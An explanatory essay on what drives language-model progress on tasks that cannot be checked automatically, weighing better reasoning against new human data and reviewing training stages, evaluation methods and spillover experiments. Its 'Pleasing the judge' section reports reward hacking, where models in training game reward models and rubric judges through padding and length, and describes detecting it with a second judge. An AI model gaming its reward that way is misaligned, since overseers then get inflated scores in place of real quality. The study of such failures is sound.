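# Better reasoning or more human data: what drives language-model progress on tasks that cannot be checked automatically

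## Which tasks are non-verifiable and how models are trained for them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text a word or part of a word at a time, based on what it has learned from an enormous body of writing about what tends to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models that have had considerable further training. Since late 2024, a growing share of that further training has used mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can mark the answers. The models have also become better over that period at writing, advice and other work that no computer can mark. This may be because the reasoning they learned on checkable problems carries over, or because AI companies keep adding new human writing, example answers and ratings for the uncheckable work. Which of these contributes more matters for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but the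 evidence is hard to interpret without knowing how the training works and how people measure improvement in work such as stories.

### What a program can check

A verifier checks whether a model's answer is correct. For a competition mathematics problem whose answer is a whole number, it can be a program that compares the number at the end of the model's answer with the known result. A second model can be the verifier when correct answers come in many wordings. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI systems, calls for a program that is nearly certain both to catch errors and to accept correct solutions. A task such as "Make this game more fun" fails the guide's rule of thumb that if two experts each wrote a checker from the problem description, any answer that passed one should pass the other.

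A task is non-verifiable if no program can decide whether an answer is correct. Examples include writing a short story, giving career advice, and judging which of two experiments a laboratory should run first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, contains sample requests for a story about a bear who visits the beach and befriends a seal, and for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

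Having many acceptable stories does not by itself rule out automatic checking. Many different programs sort a list correctly, and a verifier can pass them all. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that when the acceptability of an answer depends on who is judging, no fixed checker that looks only at the request and the answer can always be right. This applies to the story and the career advice. The research judgement has a different problem. One experiment may really be the better choice, but nobody can find out in time to reward a model for picking it.

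Checkability is a matter of degree. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores job tasks from 1 to 10, from deterministic verification to contested professional judgement. Even in mathematics, only 60.3% of problems had a single-term numerical answer that simple rules could check, according to a count by Su and colleagues cited in *CAPE* (2025). Su and colleagues also found that models marking answers in medicine, chemistry and economics agreed closely with one another when they had an expert's reference answer to compare against. A good reference answer can therefore make a task somewhat easier to check.

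Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the spectrum directly in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They gathered 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields. The judgements included which code changes maintainers accepted, which stories readers upvoted and which papers won prizes. They then predicted these judgements with programs alone, with programs plus written criteria that a model applied, and with a model trained directly on the texts and judgements. Where the trained model beat the written criteria, people evidently shared a preference that the researchers could not put into words. This unarticulated part made up 34–39% of the shared preference in creative writing and academic peer review, 28% in coding and 26% in mathematics. Preferences about jokes were surprisingly easy to put into words, with written criteria capturing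 about 85% of the shared preference on a Reddit joke forum.

On a mathematics question-and-answer site, checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the asker accepted, scoring at most 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Written criteria for clear and airtight argument scored about 0.65. These results suggest that a mathematical answer, like a story, has both checkable and uncheckable parts. They don't show that mathematics is uncheckable, because they measure which answers people chose rather than which were correct.

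### Messy tasks and hard-to-verify tasks

The blog post *"Messy" tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks* distinguishes two easily confused ways in which a task can be hard to grade. Its author had found language models useful for feedback on a complex philosophical essay, and wondered whether this showed that their skill extends to tasks whose success is hard to verify, but tentatively concluded that it did not.

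Nobody could write down a rule for which suggestions about an essay its writer will think are good, but it is easy to find out whether the writer likes a particular suggestion, because the reaction is immediate. A company can collect thousands of these reactions and train a model on them. It is hard to verify whether the suggestion leaves the essay's readers better informed, and the writer's reaction may be only weakly related to that.

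No program can settle either question, so both kinds of task count as non-verifiable here, but results on them support different conclusions. The short story is mostly messy, since pleasing the reader is much of the point. The research judgement is hard to verify. Career advice falls somewhere in between, because a client can like it today and learn in three years whether it was any good. People liking a model's essay feedback more than they used to is decent evidence of progress on messy tasks, but rather poor evidence about research judgement.

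### The stages of training, and what people put into each

Models are trained in stages. Depending on the stage, the human input (new human-made training material) is prose, example answers, or judgements such as ratings.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or word fragment, in a vast collection of human prose drawn mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large base model from Meta that was given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then Florida's governor, a senator and some unrelated calendar facts, much as a scraped web page might. Lambert says the base model determines most of the final model's potential, though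 he thinks this is less true now that companies spend so much computing power on the later stages.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model with the same next-token method, but on requests paired with good answers. The human input is the example answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the examples covered about 13,000 prompts. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI's open model Tülu 3 used about a million examples at this stage, but most were synthetic, meaning that another model had written or rewritten them. The size of such a dataset is therefore a poor measure of how much people contributed to it.

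Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) draws on judgements. It exploits an asymmetry that *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also builds on: recognising a good story is easier than writing one. In the InstructGPT work, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Its training pushes the gap between two answers' scores to match the odds that a person would prefer one to the other. The language model then writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In one line, the aim is to

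maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π is the model in training, treated as a set of probabilities over possible answers, and E is the average over prompts and answers. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π has drifted from that copy, and β sets how strongly this drift is penalized. The penalty is included because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a model trained only to maximize the score may exploit the reward model's errors.

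This scheme needs only a modest number of human ratings, since the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's final stage carried no human labels. The reward model rated responses in the labellers' place. It predicted the choices of people it had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of new people 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same objective and replaces the reward model with a verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the name, defines the reward in one line:

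v(x, y) = α if the answer y to prompt x is correct, and 0 otherwise

The constant α is the size of the reward, which the Tülu 3 team set to 10. They used roughly 30,000 prompts, including school and competition mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program can test. They also tried adding the reward model's scores to the verifier's, but got noisier results. People still write the problems and answer keys for RLVR, but nobody writes or rates stories for it. RLVR matters so much to the dispute because, if it alone improves a model's stories, new human stories or ratings cannot be the reason.

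RLVR also made thinking traces common. A thinking trace is text the model writes before its final answer, where it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made RLVR famous.

For non-verifiable tasks, companies increasingly give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts the criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall items, and gives each a weight. A rubric for career advice might make it essential to address the person's stated reason for boredom, and list "recommends resigning without asking about savings" as a pitfall. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model judge marks each item as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. People or models can write rubrics, and the prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* has a model derive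 the list from a reference answer. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 report using rubric-guided training data and a text-writing reward model for hard-to-verify tasks. The GLM-5 team's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity and coherence.

In practice, developers repeat and combine these stages. Lambert describes how DeepSeek trained R1 with RLVR, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of which were general requests, and then ran another round of reinforcement learning with both verifiers and reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for R1's successor, the company trained more than ten specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and merged them by training a single model to match their outputs. A new release that writes better stories than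 the last one has usually had more of every kind of training, so the improvement alone does not identify the cause.

### How people measure open-ended quality

The most direct method is to show a qualified person two answers and ask which is better. Researchers usually report the result as a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed comparison model. A win rate means little unless the comparison model is named. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Human judges also disagree, so the result depends on who judges. Experts are also expensive. Lambert, in the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, notes that the tasks in GDPval, a test of professional work, come from experts who average 14 years in their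 industries.

Public voting is a cheaper way to collect human judgments. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works on Chatbot Arena: a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so reputation cannot sway it, but presentation can. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined a similar French site, Compar:IA, and found that bold text and varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with votes. Arena offers a "style control" setting, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes as an attempt to separate length, formatting and tone from substance. This correction is sensible, but nobody has established how much of the style effect is bias. A clear list may make advice easier to follow, in which case the adjustment also removes some of what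 makes the answer good.

Companies can also tailor their models to voters' preferences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the best-known critique of Arena, found that some providers privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best performer, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). By contrast, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found that voters' standards rise over time, so a flat score can hide progress.

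Model judges are cheaper still, and Lambert notes that they spread once chatbots had to answer open-ended questions. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) lists their recurring biases towards their own outputs, longer answers, and whichever answer comes first. Style also affects their judgments, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that their formatting biases could penalise models trained on plainer text. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) explains that AlpacaEval, a widely used test with a model judge, has a length-controlled version that uses a simple regression to remove the effect of length. If a judge cannot recognise good writing, such corrections will not give it that ability. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that Claude 4 Opus scored 61.0% and OpenAI's o4-mini 56.6% on a benchmark of human preferences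 between pieces of writing, where guessing would score about 50%. Both models date from 2025 and newer judges may do better, but many published results rely on judges of about that strength.

Rubric scores replace one vague question with many narrow ones, and explicit criteria seem to make judges more reliable. In *SocialArena* (2026), human annotators followed detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, and the longer answer won only 51% of the time. However, the answers were short pieces of role-play, so length had little chance to affect the choice. Rubrics also introduce their own bias, because the score reflects only the criteria the rubric's author thought to list.

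### Pleasing the judge

These biases do more harm when the judge also supplies the reward than when it only measures quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a model judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training raises the total through whichever part is easiest to increase, and lengthening an answer is easier than improving its ideas. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" in a 2024 passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, and said that a model under training soon learns to game it.

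Experiments support his claim. Gao and colleagues (2023, summarised in *RubricArmor*, 2026) optimised models against one reward model and scored them with another, more trusted one. Past a certain point, more optimisation lowered the trusted score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for rubrics. Strong model judges preferred the rubric-trained model to the model it started from when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original when they were not. The rubric rewarded coverage and did little to penalise padding, factual drift or irrelevance. Using a stronger model to apply the rubric reduced the problem but did not remove it.

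Researchers can watch for this during training. *Rubric Dropout* scored the same answers every 20 steps with the training judge and with a stronger judge from a different model family. The warning sign was a widening gap between the two scores, since a constant gap might reflect only a fixed bias. Similarly, a reported gain on stories or advice is more trustworthy when it also appears under a judge unlike the one that supplied the reward. Outsiders often cannot run this test on commercial models because the companies only partly document their rubrics and training judges.

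## The two explanations and what each predicts

Models may have improved at non-verifiable tasks mainly because they reason better in general (the reasoning account) or mainly because companies added new human input for those tasks (the data account). Most people who have written about the question think both contribute but disagree about how much each does.

### The data account

Gavin Leech, who works on an annual review of AI safety research, took roughly this side in December 2025. In an essay excerpted in Conffab's *AI in 2025* (2025), he wrote that models had improved at some things companies explicitly optimised for, such as coding and vision, but not hugely at other things. He thought this fitted a picture of training as "bringing more things in-distribution rather than generalising very far". A task is in distribution if the training material contained many tasks like it. If Leech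 is right, a model that now writes better cover letters has mostly seen more good cover letters, or more ratings of them, and may write wedding speeches about as well as before.

Leech guessed, with low confidence, that only about a fifth of apparent progress was real general improvement. He attributed the rest to test questions leaking into training data, narrow training on benchmarks and on popular uses, and human cheating. He also pointed to Grok 4, for which xAI had apparently scaled up RLVR a great deal. Grok 4 got excellent benchmark results, but he considered it the most uneven model of all.

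Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, describes the work behind such progress in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. Training on the public web gave models their breadth, but progress became harder once companies had used up most of the open web. To get a model to say sensible things about a niche in healthcare, researchers may now have to find or generate a lot of text about it, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments for it to practise in. Ng thinks models do generalise, but far less than people do. He still expects rapid progress, so the data account need not be pessimistic.

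Similarly, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes companies building skills into their models, and the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that even most "algorithmic" progress has really been progress in data.

Better reasoning may not make up for missing data when the data do not show a skill at all. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three things a company can lack: data quantity (more of what it already has), data quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and data coverage (demonstrations of skills that its data do not show at all). Its training data might include many finished financial models, for example, but no record of how analysts build one step by step. Code is abundant, but examples of good research taste are rare, and a model can practise mathematics indefinitely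 without finding out which experiments experienced researchers consider promising. Forethought judges that what models learn from reinforcement learning still generalises only to a fairly limited extent. If that continues, automating AI research may require new data for most parts of the work.

But much of this task-specific material does not come from people. If a program checks whether a model booked the right flight in a simulated browser, that is RLVR. Ng's researchers may generate their healthcare text with another model. So Leech and Ng could be right that progress comes task by task, and the data account could still be false because machines produced most of the material.

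### The reasoning account

Leech had also written that, after two years of trying, it remained unclear whether reinforcement learning on tasks with a verifier helps on tasks without one. The AI researcher Jacob Pfau replied on the forum LessWrong that he strongly disagreed. He suggested asking Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to explain what a paper is about or to propose follow-up experiments. He thought that a model with only pretraining surely could not do as well.

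This comparison does not by itself favour reasoning over data, because Claude had also learned from example answers and human ratings. Pfau anticipated this problem and considered a rival model that had used the same computing power but had learned only from example answers or chat ratings. He thought it might perform as well if people wrote enough scientific and technical examples to match everything the reasoning model had generated for itself during RLVR, but that would take more human labour than any company could afford. Pfau therefore accepts that human data could in principle have produced such a model, but doubts that it did.

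Some habits that models learn from mathematics might carry over to advice. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, names two that models seem to pick up from mathematics and code: noticing a mistake and trying again, and breaking a problem into pieces. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that RLVR also teaches models to write notes that don't confuse them later, and to do things in a sensible order, such as reading the documentation before writing the code. A model advising someone who is bored at work could use all of these. It might list possible causes, notice that its first suggestion ignores the person's mortgage, and start again. Pretraining has already exposed it to a huge amount of writing about jobs and boredom, so poor use of that knowledge may have limited its advice.

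Leech accepted some of this. He said he basically never uses a model without reinforcement learning, and that backtracking is a very plausible example of a general trick models learn from RLVR. But he complained that people had been excited about much bigger effects than tidier thinking and basic work skills.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more confident. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Amodei rejected the suggestion that models' need for verification shows they are not general, and said his company sees plenty of generalisation. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, but adds that models tend to work less well outside the areas they were trained on. Amodei has a commercial interest in the answer, but he also knows what went into his company's models, which outsiders do not.

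Toner asked where besides mathematics and coding companies can grade answers automatically, and how much improvement in automatically graded areas will carry over to other tasks. Her best guess was that companies could automatically grade answers in a few more areas, covering a small share of what people want from AI. She expected enough improvement to carry over that companies would need only small, hand-curated datasets, perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples per area, to get excellent results across a much wider range of tasks. She was unsure how broad an area could be. One dataset might cover "be a personal assistant", or a company might need separate ones for booking flights and scheduling meetings.

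Toner's guess combines the two accounts, since better reasoning lets a model gain more from each piece of human input. She also gives an example of how hard the two are to tell apart. OpenAI trained Deep Research, a tool that researches questions on the web, on new browsing datasets. Toner could not tell whether the company had found a way to grade browsing automatically at large scale, or had needed only a little browsing data because the underlying model had already learned to reason.

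### Two guesses that measure different things

In their exchange, Leech and Pfau tried to make the disagreement testable. Leech proposed dividing the improvement on non-verifiable tasks by the improvement on verifiable ones, after putting both on a common scale. He guessed that the ratio would be less than 10%, where 100% would mean equal improvement on that scale.

Gains in mathematics and in short stories are hard to put on one scale, since ten points on a mathematics exam have no obvious equivalent in short stories. Spillover can instead be defined using only gains on non-verifiable tasks, as the gain from training on verifiable tasks divided by the gain from the same amount of training directly on the non-verifiable ones. If RLVR on mathematics improves a model's stories by 3 points, and the same amount of training on stories improves them by 12, the spillover is 25%.

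Pfau answered with a different quantity, a sample exchange rate, which is the number of training samples from outside a domain that have the same effect as one sample from inside it. He guessed 3 to 10 for closely related tasks, as when a model trains on more olympiad problems to get better at judging which of two proofs is clearer. He also noted that the rate would not be truly constant because of diminishing returns.

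An exchange rate of ten to one matches a spillover of 10% only if every sample adds the same amount of quality. Suppose instead that the gain from n direct samples is 10 · log₁₀(1 + n/100) points, an invented curve with diminishing returns. Ten thousand direct samples then give 20 points. At ten to one, ten thousand outside samples are worth a thousand direct ones, which give 10.4 points, so the spillover is 52%. At three to one it is 77%. A 10% spillover would require an exchange rate of about 170 to one. With diminishing returns, then, Leech's and Pfau's guesses are much further apart than they look, unless the difference comes from the tasks they had in mind. Leech was talking about non-verifiable tasks in general, whereas comparing proofs is about as close to mathematics as a non-verifiable task can get.

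There may also be no fixed rate at which mathematics problems can substitute for direct training. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of RLVR for open-ended conversation levelled off far below what direct training achieved. Once the benefit levels off, adding more mathematics problems will not close the gap.

Neither number is enough to determine which account is right about past progress, because that also depends on how much of each kind of training companies did. If gains were proportional to samples and a company ran twenty times as much checkable training as direct training, a 10% spillover would make the checkable training contribute twice as much. Diminishing returns would shrink that advantage. A program can grade an answer for almost nothing, whereas an expert's rating may cost many dollars, so a company might accept needing ten checkable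 samples to match the gain from one direct sample. Leech said he did not know which training environments the companies use and did not expect to find out.

### A simple model

The positions are easier to compare when written as an equation. For a given non-verifiable task, let

G = aR + bH + cM + dRH

Here G is the gain in quality since some older model. R is the rise in reasoning capacity since then, H is the new human input the company has added for this task, and M is the growth in model size, which stands in for the amount of pretraining. The coefficients a, b and c set how much R, H and M each contribute on their own, and d sets how much reasoning and new human input affect each other's value. Under the reasoning explanation a is large, and under the data explanation b is large.

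If Toner's guess is right, d is positive, because a model that reasons well gets more from each expert's comments on a story. But d could also be negative. If human ratings mostly teach a model to ask about savings before recommending that someone resign, and a model that reasons well would do this anyway, better reasoning and human data are partly substitutes.

*AI Verifiability as a Capability Ceiling* reports Karpathy's proposal that capability is roughly the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. Taken literally, this formula makes capability zero wherever any one factor is zero. Adding the factors instead would leave open whether reasoning helps on tasks for which nobody supplied new data, which is one of the main points in dispute.

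Take an invented example. A company's model has gained 20 points on a test of short stories since an older release. Over that time, reasoning capacity and human input each rose by two units and model size by one. Three very different sets of values fit this equally well:

| | Mostly reasoning | Mostly data | Mostly interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of a, b, c, d | 7, 1, 2, 0.5 | 1, 7, 2, 0.5 | 1, 1, 2, 3.5 |
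| Past gain on short stories | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Further gain if only reasoning rises, by two units | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Further gain if only human input rises, by two units | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Past gain on a similar task with no new human input | 16 | 4 | 4 |

In the first column, the past gain is 7 × 2 from reasoning, 1 × 2 from human input, 2 × 1 from size and 0.5 × 2 × 2 from the interaction. The second column swaps the contributions of reasoning and human input. More releases would not help tell these two columns apart while reasoning and human input rise together. Halfway through the period, when reasoning, human input and size have each made half their increase, both columns give a gain of 9.5 points. The interaction column gives 6.5, but noise could easily hide a 3-point difference on a test that depends on judges' taste.

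The predictions in the third column are hard to distinguish from the other two. If the company stops adding human input, they resemble those of the reasoning account, because the model can still build on the earlier input. On a task that never received human input, they resemble those of the data account. A single experiment could therefore easily point to the wrong explanation.

### Where the predictions differ

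**Reasoning rises while human input stays fixed.** A researcher can take one base model, train it with RLVR on mathematics alone, and compare its stories before and after. On the reasoning account, the stories should improve a lot and keep improving as training continues. On the data account, any improvement should be small or happen only once. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast, allowed that longer thinking and ratings from AI judges might help outside easily verified areas, but expected "a fixed-size improvement". A single early jump fits both accounts, so the more informative test is to double the amount of RLVR, then double it again, and check whether the stories improve each time.

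**Human input rises while reasoning stays fixed.** The researcher adds example answers or ratings for stories and does no RLVR. Large gains in substance would support the data account, while the reasoning account predicts modest gains, perhaps mostly in style. However, reasoning is difficult to keep fixed. Yin and colleagues found that training on chat prompts with a reward model raised mathematics scores nearly as much as RLVR did. A researcher who adds ratings should therefore test the model's reasoning afterwards.

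**Some domains receive little good new data.** The LessWrong commenter arielb1 predicted in 2026 that on short tasks in domains where companies have not provided a lot of good new data and training environments, Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra will not be much better than GPT-4, a model from 2023. If better reasoning drives progress, they should be a good deal better. Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, who often disagree about how fast AI will change the world, both treated this kind of evidence as important in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Cotra asked what to watch for if training on games, code and other simulated domains began to transfer to areas where data are harder to collect. Narayanan replied that such transfer was exactly the kind of thing to look out for.

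Domains that have definitely had no new data are hard to find. In the exchange with Leech, someone cited Claude's improvement at playing Pokémon as a case of generalisation, because Anthropic had apparently never trained it on the game. Leech replied that he assumes companies optimise for any widely discussed benchmark, but that an explicit denial would change his mind. The page streaming Claude's games carried one, and he accepted it. But the internet is full of Pokémon walkthroughs, as arielb1 noted in another discussion. A company can do no special training for a task and still have plenty of human writing about it in the pretraining data.

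A lack of visible improvement can also mislead. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* warns that ability on hard-to-verify tasks may build up unnoticed for some time, then seem to appear suddenly. For example, if a model's research ideas improve from hopeless to bad, users may not notice because the ideas are still not worth using. A test of neglected domains therefore needs to give credit for partial progress.

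If companies stop buying human data, progress on stories and advice should slow noticeably over the next few releases under the data account, but continue at close to its old pace under the reasoning account. In the invented example, if reasoning and model size kept rising as before, the next gain would be 18 points with the first set of values, 6 with the second, and 18 with the interaction set.

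A real halt would be harder to interpret. Models already in training would still use data companies had bought earlier, so continued progress over the first year would be weak evidence for the reasoning account. Companies would presumably also try to replace the missing human input with synthetic data. If they also stopped paying people to write mathematics problems, reasoning training could suffer, and a slowdown would no longer favor either explanation.

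### What makes the causes hard to separate

Reasoning training also depends on human work, starting with the problems and answer keys. Toner notes that R1's training worked best when DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of long reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. This material does not count as human input for stories or advice, so using it is compatible with the reasoning account. But a company's total spending on human experts will include the cost of this material, so a rise in that spending is weaker evidence for the data account than it may seem.

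Better reasoning also produces better data. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* explains that once a verifier has confirmed an answer, the thinking trace that led to it is a good example of how to solve the problem. Companies can train later models on these traces, including models that don't write long traces themselves. Someone comparing two releases might see a larger dataset and credit the data, although an earlier model's reasoning produced it. Better reasoning can also improve the judgements used in training. Facebook Research's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* describes using a trained language model to score answers on both checkable and open-ended tasks, and reports higher win rates than RLHF. If a model that reasons better also judges stories better, its scores can be used to train a model to write better stories, even if the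 model writing them reasons no better than before.

Forethought notes that, with current methods, training on purely synthetic data often works less well than training on a mixture that includes some human-made data. A small amount of human-made data may therefore have a disproportionately large effect.

Larger pretraining runs cause another problem because they increase both possible causes of progress at once. They usually include more human prose, and they also produce base models that can gain more from RLVR. The term cM corrects for this only partly. It separates out the direct effect of size, but part of R and any new human prose about the task also come from pretraining. The cleanest comparisons start from the same base model, and outsiders can make them only with models whose developers publish the base version.

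### Two further possibilities

RLVR may mostly bring out abilities that the model already learned in pretraining. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes expanding a model's capability from improving its efficiency. Training expands capability if the trained model solves at least one problem that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. It improves efficiency if both can solve a problem but the trained model does so more reliably. Taken literally, the first definition is nearly impossible to meet, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text and would eventually produce almost any answer with unlimited attempts. In practice, researchers allow a fixed number of attempts.

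*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a small experiment on 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The researchers gave the original model 64 attempts at each problem. It succeeded on about 24% of single attempts and solved all 29 at least once. The paper concludes that short training mainly makes existing ability more reliable, while longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

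More deliberate training may add more ability than ordinary RLVR, in which a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because all the attempts get the same reward. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gave guidance on a small number of problems at the edge of the model's ability until some attempts succeeded and reinforcement learning could build on them. This raised the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary RLVR did. But the new reasoning came partly from the teacher, so the result does not show that a model can go this far beyond its pretraining by itself.

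If RLVR mainly brings out ability the model already has, it could still make stories and advice much better for a while, just as the reasoning account predicts. But the gains would run out unless companies also improved pretraining, and the underlying knowledge would have come from existing human writing. This is much harder to test on advice than on school mathematics, because a researcher can check 64 numerical answers against a key but needs a good judge to tell whether any of 64 pieces of career advice was right.

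The other possibility is that companies keep reusing human preferences they have already collected. A company could run RLHF for longer, or on more prompts, with the same reward model and no new ratings. Its model's stories might then improve even though neither its reasoning training nor its supply of human input had changed. A stronger base model might also learn more from the same ratings.

This source of progress should run out too. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that the people who supplied the preferences limit what the reward can measure, so ratings from non-experts cannot show that writing is expert-level. A company could test how close it is to that limit by training one reward model on its old ratings and another on an equal number of new expert ratings, then using each to train a copy of the same language model. If independent expert readers could not tell the resulting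 stories apart, the new ratings would have added little.

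## Does training on checkable problems improve open-ended answers?

Training a small model on mathematics alone can greatly improve its answers to open-ended requests. The gain depends heavily on whether the model could already answer as an assistant, so it is hard to say how much comes from better reasoning. The most informative experiment is by Yin and colleagues (2026), who trained copies of the same base model and varied only the prompts and the reward.

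### One recipe, different prompts and rewards

A typical RLVR run uses mathematics problems and a verifier, while a typical RLHF run uses chat requests and a reward model. If the RLHF model then chats better, either the prompts or the reward could be the reason. To separate the two, Yin and colleagues started every run in their main experiment from Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model with four billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and no training as an assistant. Each run made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts with the same learning algorithm and took about three hours on eight graphics processors.

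The prompts came from three pools. The first held competition mathematics problems. The second held questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly science and engineering but also business, economics and history. The third held chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

A program verified answers to the mathematics problems, and a small model verified answers to the mixed-subject questions. The alternative reward came from an openly available reward model, which was not given the reference answers. A reward model can also score answers to mathematics problems, so the researchers could change the reward while keeping the prompts fixed.

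Two sets of requests tested open-ended quality. AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, and Arena-Hard reports a win rate against an early version of GPT-4. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a 2024 model, judged the answers to both sets. MATH500 contains 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests. All scores are percentages.

| Prompts and reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
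|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4.3 | 26.5 | 71.6 | 58.5 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 29.9 | 64.2 | 79.8 | 82.9 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 34.3 | 65.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 57.6 |
| Mixed subjects, verifier | 35.1 | 65.9 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 62.2 |
| Mixed subjects, reward model | 47.8 | 73.7 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 56.1 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 54.0 | 76.6 | 78.6 | 81.1 | 56.6 |
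| Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 56.4 |

All the trained models scored within a few points of one another on mathematics and code, but their AlpacaEval scores ranged from about 30 to 61. For models trained on mathematics problems, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. Keeping the reward model but replacing the mathematics problems with chat requests added another 26.9 points.

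The reward mattered more on mixed-subject questions, adding 12.7 points. The researchers' explanation is that answers to an economics question can vary much more in quality than correct solutions to a competition problem. A reward model can improve a model's advice only if the training prompts call for advice.

### How much spills over

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, while training on chat with a reward model raised it from 4.3 to 61.2. The spillover is the first gain divided by the second, 25.6 / 56.9, or about 45%. Yin and colleagues also ran both kinds of training on a larger base model and on a small Llama model from Meta that had already been trained as an assistant.

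| Starting model | Test | Before | Mathematics, verifier | Chat, reward model | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 17% |
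| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 6% |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two tests about the base models comes from the scale. A win rate cannot exceed 100%, so a point is usually harder to gain near the top than in the middle. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a win rate p, correct for this. On that scale, spillover is 63% on AlpacaEval and 68% on Arena-Hard for the 4B model, and 51% on both for the 8B model. The Llama figures stay low, at 20% and 7%.

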